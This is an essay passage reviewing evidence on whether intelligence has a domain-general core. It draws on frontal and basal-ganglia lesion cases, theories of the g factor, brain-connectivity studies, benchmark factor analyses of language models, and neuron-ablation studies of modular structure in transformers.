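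They first tested 44 patients with frontal damage and 33 healthy people on card sorting. People must discover by trial and error whether to sort the cards by colour, shape or number, and then find the new rule when it changes. The patients made 12.9 errors on average and the healthy people 8.0. The patients also scored 13 IQ points lower on a test of fluid intelligence. In this sample, each point of IQ went with about 0.35 fewer errors, so the difference in IQ predicts about 4.5 of the 4.9 extra errors. After adjustment for fluid intelligence, the patients were not significantly worse at card sorting or verbal fluency, though the result for fluency was close to significant. The location of the damage within the frontal lobes also made no clear difference.

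On other tests, the patients still did worse than healthy people after adjustment for fluid intelligence. One was the Hotel task, which 20 of the patients did. It gives people 15 minutes to try five jobs, including making up bills, sorting coins and proofreading. They can't finish any of the jobs and are supposed to spend some time on each, so the ideal is three minutes per job. The patients' times differed from this ideal by a total of 585 seconds on average, compared with 319 for healthy people. The patients also remained worse at explaining proverbs, at noticing when a character in a story had hurt someone by accident, and at two tests of holding back an obvious response.

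Roca and colleagues averaged the unexplained part of these five deficits and compared this average with the damage in four regions of the frontal lobes. Only damage to the front of the right frontal lobe predicted the average, with a correlation of −0.59. The researchers suggest that all five tasks require people to switch from one point of view to another. In the Hotel task, for instance, a person has to stop thinking about spelling mistakes and consider how much time is left.

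The gambling task did not fit this pattern. Fluid intelligence accounted for the patients' poor results, and patients with ventromedial damage did no worse than the others. This counts against treating the task as a pure test of how people value outcomes. But few of the patients had such damage, and Roca and colleagues suspect that a specific problem with risk would be easier to see in patients with damage on both sides, like EVR.

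Verity Smith, Duncan and colleagues returned to these questions in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, with 32 patients who had damage in many parts of the cortex. In a shorter version of the Hotel task, with three jobs in nine minutes, the patients missed the ideal times by 335 seconds, compared with 158 for healthy people. The patients' IQs were 11 points lower, but this predicts only about 42 seconds of the 177-second difference, so most of the deficit must have another source.

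Smith and colleagues also tested whether patients get stuck in whatever they are doing. People judged either whether a pictured object would fit in a shoebox or whether adding an "a" would complete a word, and a subtle change in a shape signalled when to switch. Healthy people switched about as quickly after 12 judgements of one kind as after four. Patients took about two-thirds of a second longer to switch after 12 than after four, and fluid intelligence did not explain the delay either.

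But the patients who got stuck in this way were not especially bad at the Hotel task, and neither group of difficulties was clearly linked to damage in a particular part of the brain. Damage to the multiple-demand (MD) network was related to the patients' IQs, but not clearly to their results on the lifelike tasks. The six patients who did worst on these tasks relative to their IQ had lesions scattered across the brain. Even among the 14 patients with purely frontal damage, the worst results did not come mainly from those with damage at the front of the lobe, although 14 patients are too few to overturn the earlier finding.

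Smith and colleagues conclude that lifelike tasks need many mental processes at once, so damage almost anywhere in the brain can disrupt them. If they are right, one patient may fail at errands by forgetting the time, another by misreading the list, and a third by staying too long in the first shop. A patient who fails has therefore not necessarily lost a special faculty for pursuing goals. Organising one's goals would then be partly separate from fluid intelligence, mainly because it also depends on many other processes.

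### People who start almost nothing

People keep their reasoning but lose their purpose most clearly after damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that work in loops with the frontal lobes. Dominique Laplane and his colleagues in Paris described two patients who became almost completely inactive after damage to this area, one from a wasp sting and the other from carbon monoxide poisoning. Both could move normally and act properly when told to. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues later reported eight such patients, who had lost their drive but kept their intellectual abilities. Names for the condition include loss of psychic self-activation and athymhormia.

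In *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, the neurologist Michel Habib describes a 60-year-old professor who used to start work at three in the morning. After several tiny strokes, he did things only because he felt he ought to. He still taught sometimes, as a routine, and went to board meetings, where he never spoke first. With Habib, he sat silent and still until asked a question, then answered briefly and appropriately. When Habib asked what he had been thinking about during these silences, he always said he had been thinking of nothing. This lasted at least seven years, during which he never seemed sad, anxious or bored.

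Another patient Habib discusses was a woman of 19. One morning her parents left her on a bench in a Corsican village to rest before coming home, and they found her in the same place after sunset. On another day she got badly sunburnt on a beach because she did not follow the shade of her umbrella as it moved. She presumably knew how to get home and how to avoid the sun, but neither the knowledge nor the discomfort made her act.

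The professor's memory and concentration were normal and his general intellectual level was high, but he could not find even the first rule of the card-sorting test in 50 attempts. Poor card sorting often reflects low fluid intelligence, so he may have lost more intelligence than his conversation suggested. Or, since the test requires people to come up with their own guesses, he may have reasoned well enough but not bothered to try a different rule. Another patient of Habib's, a retired police officer who could go more than a day without asking for food, scored within normal limits except for moderate difficulty on tests of frontal function.

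*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) gives scores for a patient, LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose heart stopped after a heroin overdose. When he came out of a coma, he did not speak or do anything unless someone prompted him.

| Test | Healthy average | LD after 15 months | LD after 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices (IQ scale) | 100 | 99 | 92 |
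| Verbal part of an intelligence battery | 100 | 79 | 84 |
| Words produced from a given letter | 16 | 3 | 9 |
| Card-sorting rules found | 5 | 2 | 3 |

LD's score on Raven's matrix puzzles was average at 15 months, when he still had very little drive. By 36 months, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference had improved by about 75%, but his Raven's score had not risen. His other test results were poor throughout. He went shopping, chose films to watch and said he was dreaming again. He had largely regained the ability to start simple actions, but he still depended on other people to plan anything complicated.

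Habib also discusses a travelling salesman of 58 who recovered in the opposite order. Two small strokes in the thalamus, which connects the basal ganglia back to the cortex, left him passive and impaired his memory and abstract reasoning. Over the next year his memory and reasoning recovered, but he still stayed in bed each morning until someone encouraged him to get up. Riveros and colleagues cite two further patients with damage to different parts of the pallidum, a structure in the basal ganglia. Damage to the upper part impaired mental control and spared self-started action, while damage to the lower part did the reverse. Together, these cases make up a double dissociation between drive and several abilities that help people reason.

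Neurologists disagree about what the damage does. Laplane thought the basal ganglia normally activate the frontal cortex, and brain scans of seven of his patients showed unusually low activity there. Habib thinks the damage cuts a more specific connection, which turns the emotional value of something into a reason to move or think. The salesman's recovery supports Habib's view, since if his frontal cortex were simply underactive, his reasoning should have stayed poor too. Damage at several points along the same loop also produces much the same condition, provided it interrupts the loop on both sides of the brain.

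### How far the separation goes

All this evidence comes from small groups and single patients, and doctors are more likely to write up a striking case than a dull one. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through Phineas Gage's skull, after which he reportedly stopped caring about his commitments and other people's feelings. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* describes a patient with a very similar injury who showed almost none of the expected changes over eight years of testing. Only more demanding tests revealed subtle problems. The effects of an injury on one patient are therefore a poor guide to what the same injury would do to someone else. LD and the salesman are more informative, because each recovered one ability but not another.

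The tests also supply the goal, because the examiner has already decided that a matrix puzzle is worth solving and that the patient should solve it now. Ruthenis could therefore say that these patients still reason toward a goal but wait for someone to provide it. That is a fair defense of the narrow claim that each piece of reasoning needs an objective. It doesn't support the stronger claim that a mind able to reason about new problems will also find and pursue its own goals. The professor could discuss any topic his doctor brought up, but he didn't start a conversation about anything himself for seven years.

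These patients were adults when their brains were damaged, which makes their cases harder to interpret. The professor had spent decades learning because he wanted to, and his remaining habits of work dated from that time. His case is therefore compatible with Byrnes's suggestion that a learner needs curiosity to become intelligent at all. The cases are good evidence that an adult can still reason after losing most of the drive to act, and goal neglect is some evidence that reasoning and following through on an instruction depend partly on the same mechanisms. But a child who had never wanted anything might not have learned to reason in the first place, and we cannot test that by studying injuries in adulthood.

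## Whether a general factor in test scores reveals a core

Patients with suitable brain damage are scarce, but psychologists have given mental tests to enormous numbers of healthy people. Many people take g, the general factor in the scores, as evidence that a single thing in the mind helps with every test. If they are right, test scores have reflected a domain-general core for more than a century.

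### Spearman's inference

Charles Spearman argued for a general factor from the pattern of the correlations between tests, which is better evidence than the bare fact that scores correlate. If one underlying cause affects every test and nothing else links them, any two tests should correlate at the product of their weights, where a test's weight is its correlation with that cause. If vocabulary has a weight of 0.8, arithmetic 0.7 and judging musical pitch 0.5, then vocabulary and arithmetic should correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and pitch at 0.40, and arithmetic and pitch at 0.35.

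With only three tests, a researcher can nearly always find weights that fit, so a good fit is little evidence for the theory. A fourth test makes the theory easier to refute. The correlation between tests 1 and 2 times the correlation between tests 3 and 4 should equal the correlation between tests 1 and 3 times the correlation between tests 2 and 4, because each product contains all four weights once. Spearman found roughly this pattern and concluded that people differ in their amount of general "mental energy".

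*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes the statistical regularity in test scores, which hardly anyone disputes, from the claim that a single capacity causes it. People who accept the causal claim disagree about what the capacity is. The psychologist Arthur Jensen thought it was the speed or efficiency of the brain's processing, while in another theory it is a network that joins the frontal and parietal lobes. Only the network would be much like a core, because faster neurons would improve every specialised part of the brain even if the parts had no component in common.

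### Thomson's model

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's pattern can appear without any general cause. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small processes, and how well one works in a person is unrelated to how well any other works. Each test uses a random selection of these processes, and a person's score is the sum of how well those processes work.

Say that test A uses 60% of the processes and test B uses 50%. On average they will share 300 processes, since 60% of B's 500 will also be among A's 600. Their expected correlation is the number they share divided by the square root of the product of the numbers they use:

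300 / √(600 × 500) ≈ 0.55.

More generally, if two tests use shares p and q of the processes, their expected correlation is √(pq). The table gives the results for four tests.

| | Test B (50%) | Test C (40%) | Test D (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A (60%) | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Test B (50%) | | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Test C (40%) | | | 0.35 |

These correlations pass Spearman's check. The correlation of A with B times that of C with D is 0.19, and the other two pairings give the same product. A single factor fits the whole table perfectly, with weights equal to the square roots of the shares (0.77, 0.71, 0.63 and 0.55), so a statistician who saw only the scores would take them for a textbook case of g.

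All four tests will by chance share a few of the 1,000 processes, but the tests in a longer battery will probably share none. If ten tests each use 40% of the processes, the expected number common to all ten is about 0.1. Yet every pair of tests still correlates at 0.40, and g accounts for 40% of the differences in scores, about the same as in real people.

Thomson's model shows that the correlations would look the same whether or not the mind has a core, so they can't be used to prove that there is one. The model doesn't show that the mind lacks a core, and it is too simple as a description of the brain. Real tests don't draw on processes at random, since two memory tests have more in common than a memory test and a test of speed. And if the processes were spread evenly through the brain, the location of damage should hardly matter, but in lesion studies, damage in some places lowers reasoning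 or g much more than damage elsewhere.

### Abilities that help one another

In 2006, Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed another explanation, mutualism, in which separate abilities help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow harder explanations and so learns to reason better, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. The abilities end up correlated even if they had nothing in common at the start.

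A small example shows how this works. Suppose reasoning would reach level a without any help, and vocabulary would reach level b. If each also gains a fraction m of the other's level, they settle at

reasoning = a + m × vocabulary, and vocabulary = b + m × reasoning.

If m is 0.2, a child with potentials of a = 10 for reasoning and b = 10 for vocabulary ends up with 12.5 for both abilities. A second child with a = 10 but b = 5 ends up with about 11.5 for reasoning and 7.3 for vocabulary. The second child reasons less well only because a weaker vocabulary gave less help. If a and b vary equally and independently across many children, the final abilities correlate at 2m / (1 + m²), or about 0.38. With more than two abilities, weaker links between each pair can produce the same correlation.

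*Mitochondrial Functioning ≠ General Intelligence* describes a later model, from 2019, in which g emerges as a developing mind connects facts and procedures to one another. In both models, g is a real feature of the scores, but no single part of a child's brain produces it.

### Executive processes as a bottleneck

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) is closer to Duncan's view. It holds that most test questions need some specialised processes, such as those for handling words or shapes, and some executive processes, such as those that keep attention on the task. A person who fails at either kind gets the question wrong. In a simplified form,

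chance of success = chance that the executive steps succeed × chance that the specialised steps succeed.

Someone who succeeds at 95% of verbal and spatial steps but only 60% of executive steps will answer 57% of verbal questions and 57% of spatial questions correctly. Someone who succeeds at 95% of verbal and executive steps but only 60% of spatial steps will also get 57% on the spatial test, but about 90% on the verbal one. Unlike a weak specialised process, which lowers scores on one kind of test, a weak executive process lowers them on many.

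According to Kovacs and Conway, different tests use different but overlapping sets of executive processes, and no single process has to take part in every test. Many of these processes could be located in the multiple-demand (MD) network, which would then behave much like a core in experiments despite being a collection of parts.

### How to tell the explanations apart

If g is a single cause, anything that strengthens or weakens it should change all test scores in proportion to each test's weight on g. Mutualism predicts that gains in one ability help other abilities later. A child whose vocabulary grows unusually fast this year should make better progress in reasoning next year, and the correlations between abilities should be weaker in young children than in older ones. There is no reason to expect either result if g is a single cause with a fixed influence on every test.

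Process overlap theory predicts that damage to one executive process will impair performance on many tests but not on those that don't need that process, even when both cover the same subject. It also predicts stronger correlations between tests among people with weak executive processes, because those processes limit more of their answers. Thomson's model predicts that two tests will correlate more if they use more of the same mechanisms.

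These explanations can be true together. Children's abilities could strengthen one another while also sharing a bottleneck, so evidence for mutualism would not rule out a core.

### Splitting g with brain scans

In *Fractionating Human Intelligence*, Adam Hampshire and colleagues (2012) looked for the brain systems that different tests share. They scanned 16 people doing 12 mental tests and found that the MD regions divided into networks, with one more involved in holding information in mind and another in reasoning. They also analysed the scores of more than 44,000 people who had taken the tests online, and found separate components for short-term memory, reasoning and verbal ability. In their view, an overall g appears because most tests require more than one of these systems.

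Critics pointed out that Hampshire and colleagues had used a technique that forces the components to be uncorrelated, so it could not have revealed a common cause behind them. Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and Beth Visser argued in 2014 that a model with correlated abilities and a g above them described the scores better. Richard Haier and others objected that 16 people were too few to establish how the brain divides intelligence. Hampshire's group answered that we should expect such a g if tests use several systems at once. That reply is fair, but it also means that the scores cannot show which side is right.

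In a later, larger study of the same 12 tests, *Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences*, Soreq, Violante, Hampshire and colleagues (2021) adapted Thomson's model to the brain. They replaced Thomson's small processes with connections between brain regions, and proposed that each task brings together its own temporary network. On this account, a region such as one in the MD network looks domain-general because it joins many of these networks.

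Soreq and colleagues scanned 60 healthy young adults during 12 tasks. More than half of the brain tissue that became active in any task was active in at least nine of them, which is the usual evidence for a shared network. But the pattern of activity depended on the task. The researchers trained a computer program on data from three-quarters of the volunteers and tested whether it could identify which task each of the others was doing. Guessing would be right 8% of the time. The program was right 38% of the time using only activity in regions that all 12 tasks activated, 69% using changes in the connections across the whole cortex, and 74% using both activity and connections.

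They also tested Thomson's prediction directly. Tasks with similar patterns of scores in the internet data tended to activate similar parts of the brain, with a correlation of 0.63 across the 66 pairs of tasks. The program could more easily identify which task a person was doing if the person did well on it, as we would expect if intelligence partly consists of setting up the right network for each task.

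This is good evidence that the shared regions do not do the same thing in every task. It is weaker evidence against a core, because a computer's processor also has a different pattern of activity for each program. The correlation of 0.63 also favours Thomson less clearly than it seems to. People who believe in g usually accept that similar tests also share narrower abilities, so they too would expect such tests to use similar parts of the brain.

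### Intelligence in the wiring of the whole brain

Wilcox, Barbey and colleagues (2026), in *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome*, attribute g to the organisation of the whole brain. They combined maps of nerve fibres with recordings of resting brain activity in 831 healthy young adults. People's g scores were related to connections in many networks, especially to weak, long-distance connections. Higher g was also associated with a "small-world" layout, in which neighbouring regions form tight clusters but a signal can reach any other cluster in a few steps. Petrova (2026), in *Scientists just mapped the brain architecture that underlies human intelligence*, reports that the whole brain predicted g more accurately than any single network did, and that the team checked its results in another 145 people.

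Another large study, described in Petrova's (2026) *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study*, found almost the opposite for some of these measures. Fiona Molloy, Chandra Sripada and their colleagues examined resting brain activity in 5,937 children and 847 adults. Nine measures of the whole brain's organisation, including small-worldness, had no meaningful relationship with general ability, but measures of how individual regions connect to their neighbours did predict it. The adults came from the same project as Wilcox's volunteers, so the disagreement probably has more to do with the methods than with who was studied. Molloy's team used only brain activity, while Wilcox's team also used the brain's physical wiring.

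Wilcox and colleagues also found that people with higher g had more regions with strong "modal control", which is meant to measure how well a region can push the brain into hard-to-reach states. A central controller would plausibly do this, but the measure may reveal little about control. Ng, Feusner and Hawco (2026), in *Structural and dynamic functional controllability*, point out that its standard formula amounts to squaring the strengths of a region's connections and adding them up. In their data, modal control predicted intelligence about as well as the plain sum of those strengths.

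The link between g and widespread wiring is more secure, though modest. Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (2026), in *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, studied 38,824 people in three groups. They estimated the number of fibres connecting each of 85 brain regions to its neighbours, and this number was significantly related to g for 72 of the regions. Part of this may reflect brain size, because the number of fibres correlated at 0.80 with total brain volume. The average relationship with g fell from 0.10 to 0.03 when the researchers adjusted for the size of the regions.

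All these studies investigate why some healthy people score higher than others, which is a different question from what a mind needs in order to reason. In a race between cars with identical engines, the tyres might best predict lap times, but no car could move without its engine. Likewise, a frontal network might be essential to reasoning even if small differences in wiring elsewhere explain most of the variation among healthy adults. The results count against the idea that g measures the strength of one network, but not much against the existence of a core.

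### The general factor in language models

Researchers can look for g in AI by treating each language model as a person and each benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks, as a mental test. They keep finding a general factor larger than the human one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the share at almost 70%, though it finds up to three factors that are stronger than chance would produce.

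The general factor extends to creative work. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), which compares 83 models in six areas of creativity, the factor accounts for 81.5% of the variation in scores. The share was 85.5% when language models judged the answers and 73.6% when fixed formulas scored them. Biases the judges share may therefore inflate the factor somewhat, but they cannot explain most of it.

The most obvious explanation for such a large factor is that the models differ greatly in overall quality. If a psychologist tested children aged 5 to 15 together, the older ones would do better at everything and g would look very large. Krakauer examined this possibility with 19 models and five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. The general factor accounted for 90% of the variation, and for 77% after Krakauer removed the steady improvement in scores over time. Progress over time therefore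 explains only a modest part of the factor, at least in this small sample. But release date is only a rough guide to quality, because companies often release a large model and a small, cheap one in the same month.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have started specialising. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 80% over the next six months, and then to 64%. The last figure comes from only four models, which is too few to support a trend. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once most of them get nearly everything right, and this alone can weaken the correlations.

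Krakauer also found that after removing the general factor from the five benchmarks, the leftover scores correlated at −0.24 on average, and inferred that models gain one skill at the expense of another. A simpler explanation is that the benchmarks had almost equal weights, so each model's five leftover scores must add up to nearly zero. Five numbers that vary equally and always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The exceptions are more informative, because competition mathematics still correlated with advanced science (0.59) and simple arithmetic with programming (0.53), which suggests that there are narrower abilities beneath the general one.

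### Model size and training data

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looked at how a model's size, meaning the number of adjustable values in its network, affects its test scores. The scores came from a public leaderboard and covered 19 kinds of puzzle, such as tracking swapped objects or spotting sarcasm. Size accounted for 12% to 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the kind of puzzle. When Kearns subtracted the score that a model's size would predict, the average correlation between puzzles fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size is evidently an important part of the general factor, but most of the correlation remains without it.

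Kearns thinks size has a deeper effect. In an ordinary analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that all the factors explained together. In an analysis that included size, three factors replaced it, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. However, that analysis also rescaled the scores, so that going from 98% to 99% counted for more than going from 50% to 51%. Rescaling alone gave shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, so it was enough to break up the dominant factor. Researchers who use the same scores can find one large factor or several smaller ones depending on how they scale them, a choice that has nothing to do with how the models work.

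Training data are harder to assess, and neither Krakauer nor Kearns measures them. A general factor requires differences between models, so text that every model has read cannot produce one, though people often suggest that shared internet text does. The differences could come from how much text developers collect and how carefully they clean it. A company with more money can buy better data on chemistry, law and programming all at once, just as the manufacturer put better versions of three separate programs in the more expensive boxes.

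Kearns also describes an earlier analysis by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024), who found a general factor of about 66% among 591 language models. They tried to separate fluid reasoning from stored knowledge, as psychologists do with people, but found no acceptable statistical model that did so. They concluded that the factor measured achievement more than intelligence. This fits Ruthenis's claim that language models had crystallized intelligence without the fluid kind. But the language models in the analysis all predate mid-March 2024, and failing to separate two abilities is weak evidence that one of them is missing.

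We would therefore expect a general factor among language models both if they contained a core and if richer developers simply improved everything at once. To choose between these explanations, researchers have to intervene inside a single model and see which abilities change together.

### Strange intelligence

Some philosophers doubt that a single scale of intelligence makes sense for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. There are countless goals and environments, and no natural way to decide how much each should count. Equally reasonable weightings might rank a language model above or below an ape. Humans do badly in most environments too, since our plans would fail quickly in the deep sea or interstellar space.

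Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have a "strange" intelligence, which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within the same subject. So neither a silly mistake nor a high IQ score shows whether a system has general intelligence. Skill at the puzzles in IQ tests may go with other abilities in people, but it might not in a machine.

This is compatible with the large general factor in language models. Suppose three models score 90, 92 and 94 on chemistry questions, and 10, 12 and 14 on reading clocks. The two tests correlate perfectly, although all three models do well on chemistry and badly on clocks. Factor analysis uses only the differences between models, not the average score on each test, so it can't detect a strange pattern of strengths and weaknesses that every model shares.

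The general factor limits how far the argument about weights applies. If one model beats another on every test, it ranks higher however the tests are weighted. When scores correlate strongly, many pairs of models will come close to this, and a single scale will rank the models fairly well. The scale is much less useful for comparing a language model with a person, because each is far better than the other at some things.

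Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, conclude that developers should measure how widely and reliably a system performs, without assuming that one hidden quality explains its performance. They imagine engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains a robot to do well across all three. Another looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and fails, because the sports make incompatible demands. The example shows that someone can aim for breadth without believing in a common quality. But Dhar and colleagues only assume that the demands are incompatible. A real robot might use the same balance and ball-tracking in every game.

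## Whether trained language models contain a core

Language models are a useful second case, after the brain, because their usual design, the transformer, does not determine whether they have a core. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a long list of numbers. The list passes through dozens of layers, each of which computes an update from the list and adds it. One part of a layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, so the list for the word "it" can include what the text said about a dog two sentences before. Another part, the feed-forward network, then processes each token separately with thousands of units called neurons.

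A language model's layers all have the same structure, and designers do not assign any of them a function. Training could spread every ability across the whole network, divide abilities among specialized parts, or produce one set of neurons that every difficult problem requires.

Finding a piece of information inside a network does not show that the network uses it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A sensitive enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not use the word. To test whether a network uses the information, researchers have to change the network's activity and see whether its answers change.

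### How to find the neurons that matter

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues did this for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. One of the researchers was Evelina Fedorenko, who had worked with Duncan on the multiple-demand (MD) network. The tasks cover four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain. Eight concern language, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Twenty involve formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and predicting what a short program will print. Nine are about the physical world, such as whether a rubber duck floats, and nine are about people, such as how someone feels after losing a competition.

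Each problem has two versions that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Han and colleagues ran both versions through the model and recorded how active each feed-forward neuron was just before the answer. They also calculated how much a small change in each neuron's activity would affect the model's preference for the right answer. A method called attribution patching combines these measurements:

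score = (activity in the original − activity in the altered version) × influence on the answer.

Suppose a neuron has an activity of 2.0 for 86 + 15 and 0.5 for 86 + 16, and each unit of activity adds 0.3 to the model's preference for 101 over 102. Its score is 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, which estimates how much that preference would weaken on 86 + 15 if the neuron's activity were 0.5 instead of 2.0. A neuron scores zero if it has no influence on the answer or if its activity is the same for both sums.

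Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the problems in a task and kept the top 0.1%, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. The method avoids replacing more than a million neurons one at a time, but it assumes that an effect grows in proportion to the change in activity, so they checked the results by ablation.

### Separate neurons for separate domains

Han and colleagues measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons on both tasks' lists by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each list had 1,000 neurons, two tasks in the same domain would share about 229 of them and two tasks in different domains about 58. When a computer program sorted the tasks into four groups using only these overlaps, the groups largely matched the four domains.

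The ablations disrupted the neurons that mattered most for one task while the model did another. They set each neuron to the activity it would have had in the altered version of the problem, rather than to zero. This pushes the model toward the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in that domain (points) | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other domains (points) |
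|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning strongly influences the overall average because it accounts for about two-thirds of the within-domain task pairs. If the four domains counted equally, the average fall within a domain would be about 19 points. The result for social reasoning was not statistically significant, so the evidence for a separate set of social neurons is weaker than the evidence for separate sets in the other domains.

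One example resembles a double dissociation in patients. Han and colleagues asked a model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. With its language neurons disabled, the model explained the physics correctly but in faulty English. With its physical reasoning neurons disabled, it wrote grammatical sentences but got the physics wrong.

Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, which might be enough to make their neurons overlap. Han and colleagues therefore used four methods to measure how similar the prompts were in meaning. After adjusting for this similarity, they found that the domains still predicted the overlap, although the effect was much smaller with the one method that compared the meanings of whole sentences.

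They also repeated the analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters. It did well on the language tasks but failed nearly all the reasoning problems, usually because it gave the same answer to both versions of a problem. Its language neurons were separate from the rest, but its neurons for formal, physical and social reasoning did not form distinct groups. The test materials alone therefore can't explain the four-way division.

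It is less clear that the division appears because a model learns to reason. Attribution patching identifies whatever changes the answer, and GPT-2's answers rarely changed, so the method would probably have found little structure in its reasoning neurons however they were organised. Testing one model repeatedly during its training would be more informative.

### Why training might separate abilities

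The brain may be specialised simply to save energy. It uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and it uses less when only a few neurons are active at a time. Training doesn't penalise a language model for having many active neurons, so the separation that Han and colleagues found must have some other cause.

They suggest that using different neurons for different tasks avoids interference. To predict the end of a detective novel, a model may have to rule out suspects, guess at motives and work out whether a bullet could have come through the window, all while following the grammar. If the same neurons represented all of this at once, the signals could get mixed up. Learning would suffer too. If the same neurons helped with long division and with recognising embarrassment, a correction that improved the division would slightly disturb the judgements about embarrassment.

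This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it, because they did not vary the amount of interference. If it is right, some tasks should also share neurons, because a correction that helps one task should help another that needs the same calculation. Arithmetic and computer code do share many neurons in these models.

Han and colleagues compare the similarity between brains and models to echolocation, which bats and whales evolved separately. If two very different processes arrive at the same solution, the problem may favour it. But the models learned from text people wrote, so they are less independent of human minds than bats are of whales. Much of that text already keeps the domains apart. Programming manuals, for example, contain little about embarrassment.

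### What a core could do without being found

These results count against the idea that one small group of feed-forward neurons performs most of the computation in every kind of reasoning. They don't rule out a core, because attribution patching would miss a component that is equally active on both versions of a problem. A component that identifies the problem as a sum, or stores the instructions, would have much the same activity for 86 + 15 as for 86 + 16. In people, the MD core seems to represent mainly which task a person is doing, and the task is the same in both versions. A similar component in a language model could therefore be essential and still score close to zero.

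The method also leaves out attention, which selects and combines information from different parts of the text. On Duncan's theory, this is the core's main function, so attention is one of the first places to look for a core. Han and colleagues recorded activity only at the last token before the answer, so they would have missed neurons that contributed earlier, while the model was processing the question.

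The problems were short and fairly easy for these models. Han and colleagues used only problems that a model got right in both versions, and almost all the answers were a word, a number or a brief phrase. A core should matter most when a problem is new and has several steps that the solver must work out. Ruthenis, who thinks language models consist of ready-made modules, would also expect separate neurons for familiar sums and familiar social situations. To test for a core, researchers would need long, unfamiliar problems in every domain.

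The small overlap between domains may still be important. Two random lists of 1,000 neurons from a model with a million would share about one, whereas tasks in different domains share the equivalent of 58. When Han and colleagues lengthened the lists to include the top 5% of neurons, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. Longer lists overlap more anyway, but many of the less influential neurons evidently help with several kinds of task. We would have much better evidence for a core if researchers disabled only the neurons that all four domains share and the model then failed at reasoning but still wrote fluently.

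Every task a language model performs requires the residual stream, the list of numbers passed from layer to layer. But a channel can be necessary for every task without controlling any of them, as the common pool is in Barrett's theory of modules.

### Searches for units that respond to difficulty

Han and colleagues treat the MD network as the brain's system for formal reasoning, although neuroscientists identify it by its response to difficulty in many kinds of task. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked for something closer to the neuroscientists' definition in ten models with up to 13 billion parameters. They used a method from brain imaging, comparing activity in two conditions and picking the units with the largest difference.

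The method worked well for language. They identified the 1% of units that responded most strongly to sentences compared with strings of made-up words, and set those units to zero. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", one model then repeated the word "fool". When they removed the same number of random units instead, the model still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". In all ten models, removing the language units did much more damage than removing random ones.

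To find MD-like units, they compared how units responded to hard and easy sums. If the units that responded most to the hard sums are MD-like, removing them should lower scores most on the hardest questions in a mathematics test. This happened in only three of the ten models. They also looked for units that help a model work out what other people believe, and found them in four.

People with aphasia can lose most of their language and still reason, but AlKhamissi and colleagues did not reproduce this in language models. They removed a model's language units, 1% of the units in the residual stream, which feeds all later layers. The model could then not process any question, so it failed at everything. Han and colleagues found almost no effect on other domains when they disrupted language neurons, but these were only 0.1% of the neurons in the feed-forward networks.

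Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the search in 16 models with up to 90 billion parameters, some of which could also process images. This time they compared the chosen units with both random units and the units that had responded least. Removing the chosen units did no more damage than removing the others. On the mathematics test, removing the least responsive units did the most damage.

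They also found that removing the units chosen with hard sums impaired social reasoning more than removing the units chosen with social stories. This is roughly what we would expect if the sums had revealed a core. But removing a core should also do more damage than removing the least responsive units, and removing the units chosen with sums did not. More likely, the comparison picked out units for reasons that had little to do with their importance. A unit can be very active during hard sums without helping to solve them, just as a brain region can in imaging studies.

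The failure to find an MD-like set of units is weak evidence that none exists, because the search relied on a single contrast between hard and easy addition and subtraction. A better search would look for units that respond to difficulty across sums, stories and physical puzzles, as Fedorenko and Duncan did in people with seven tasks.

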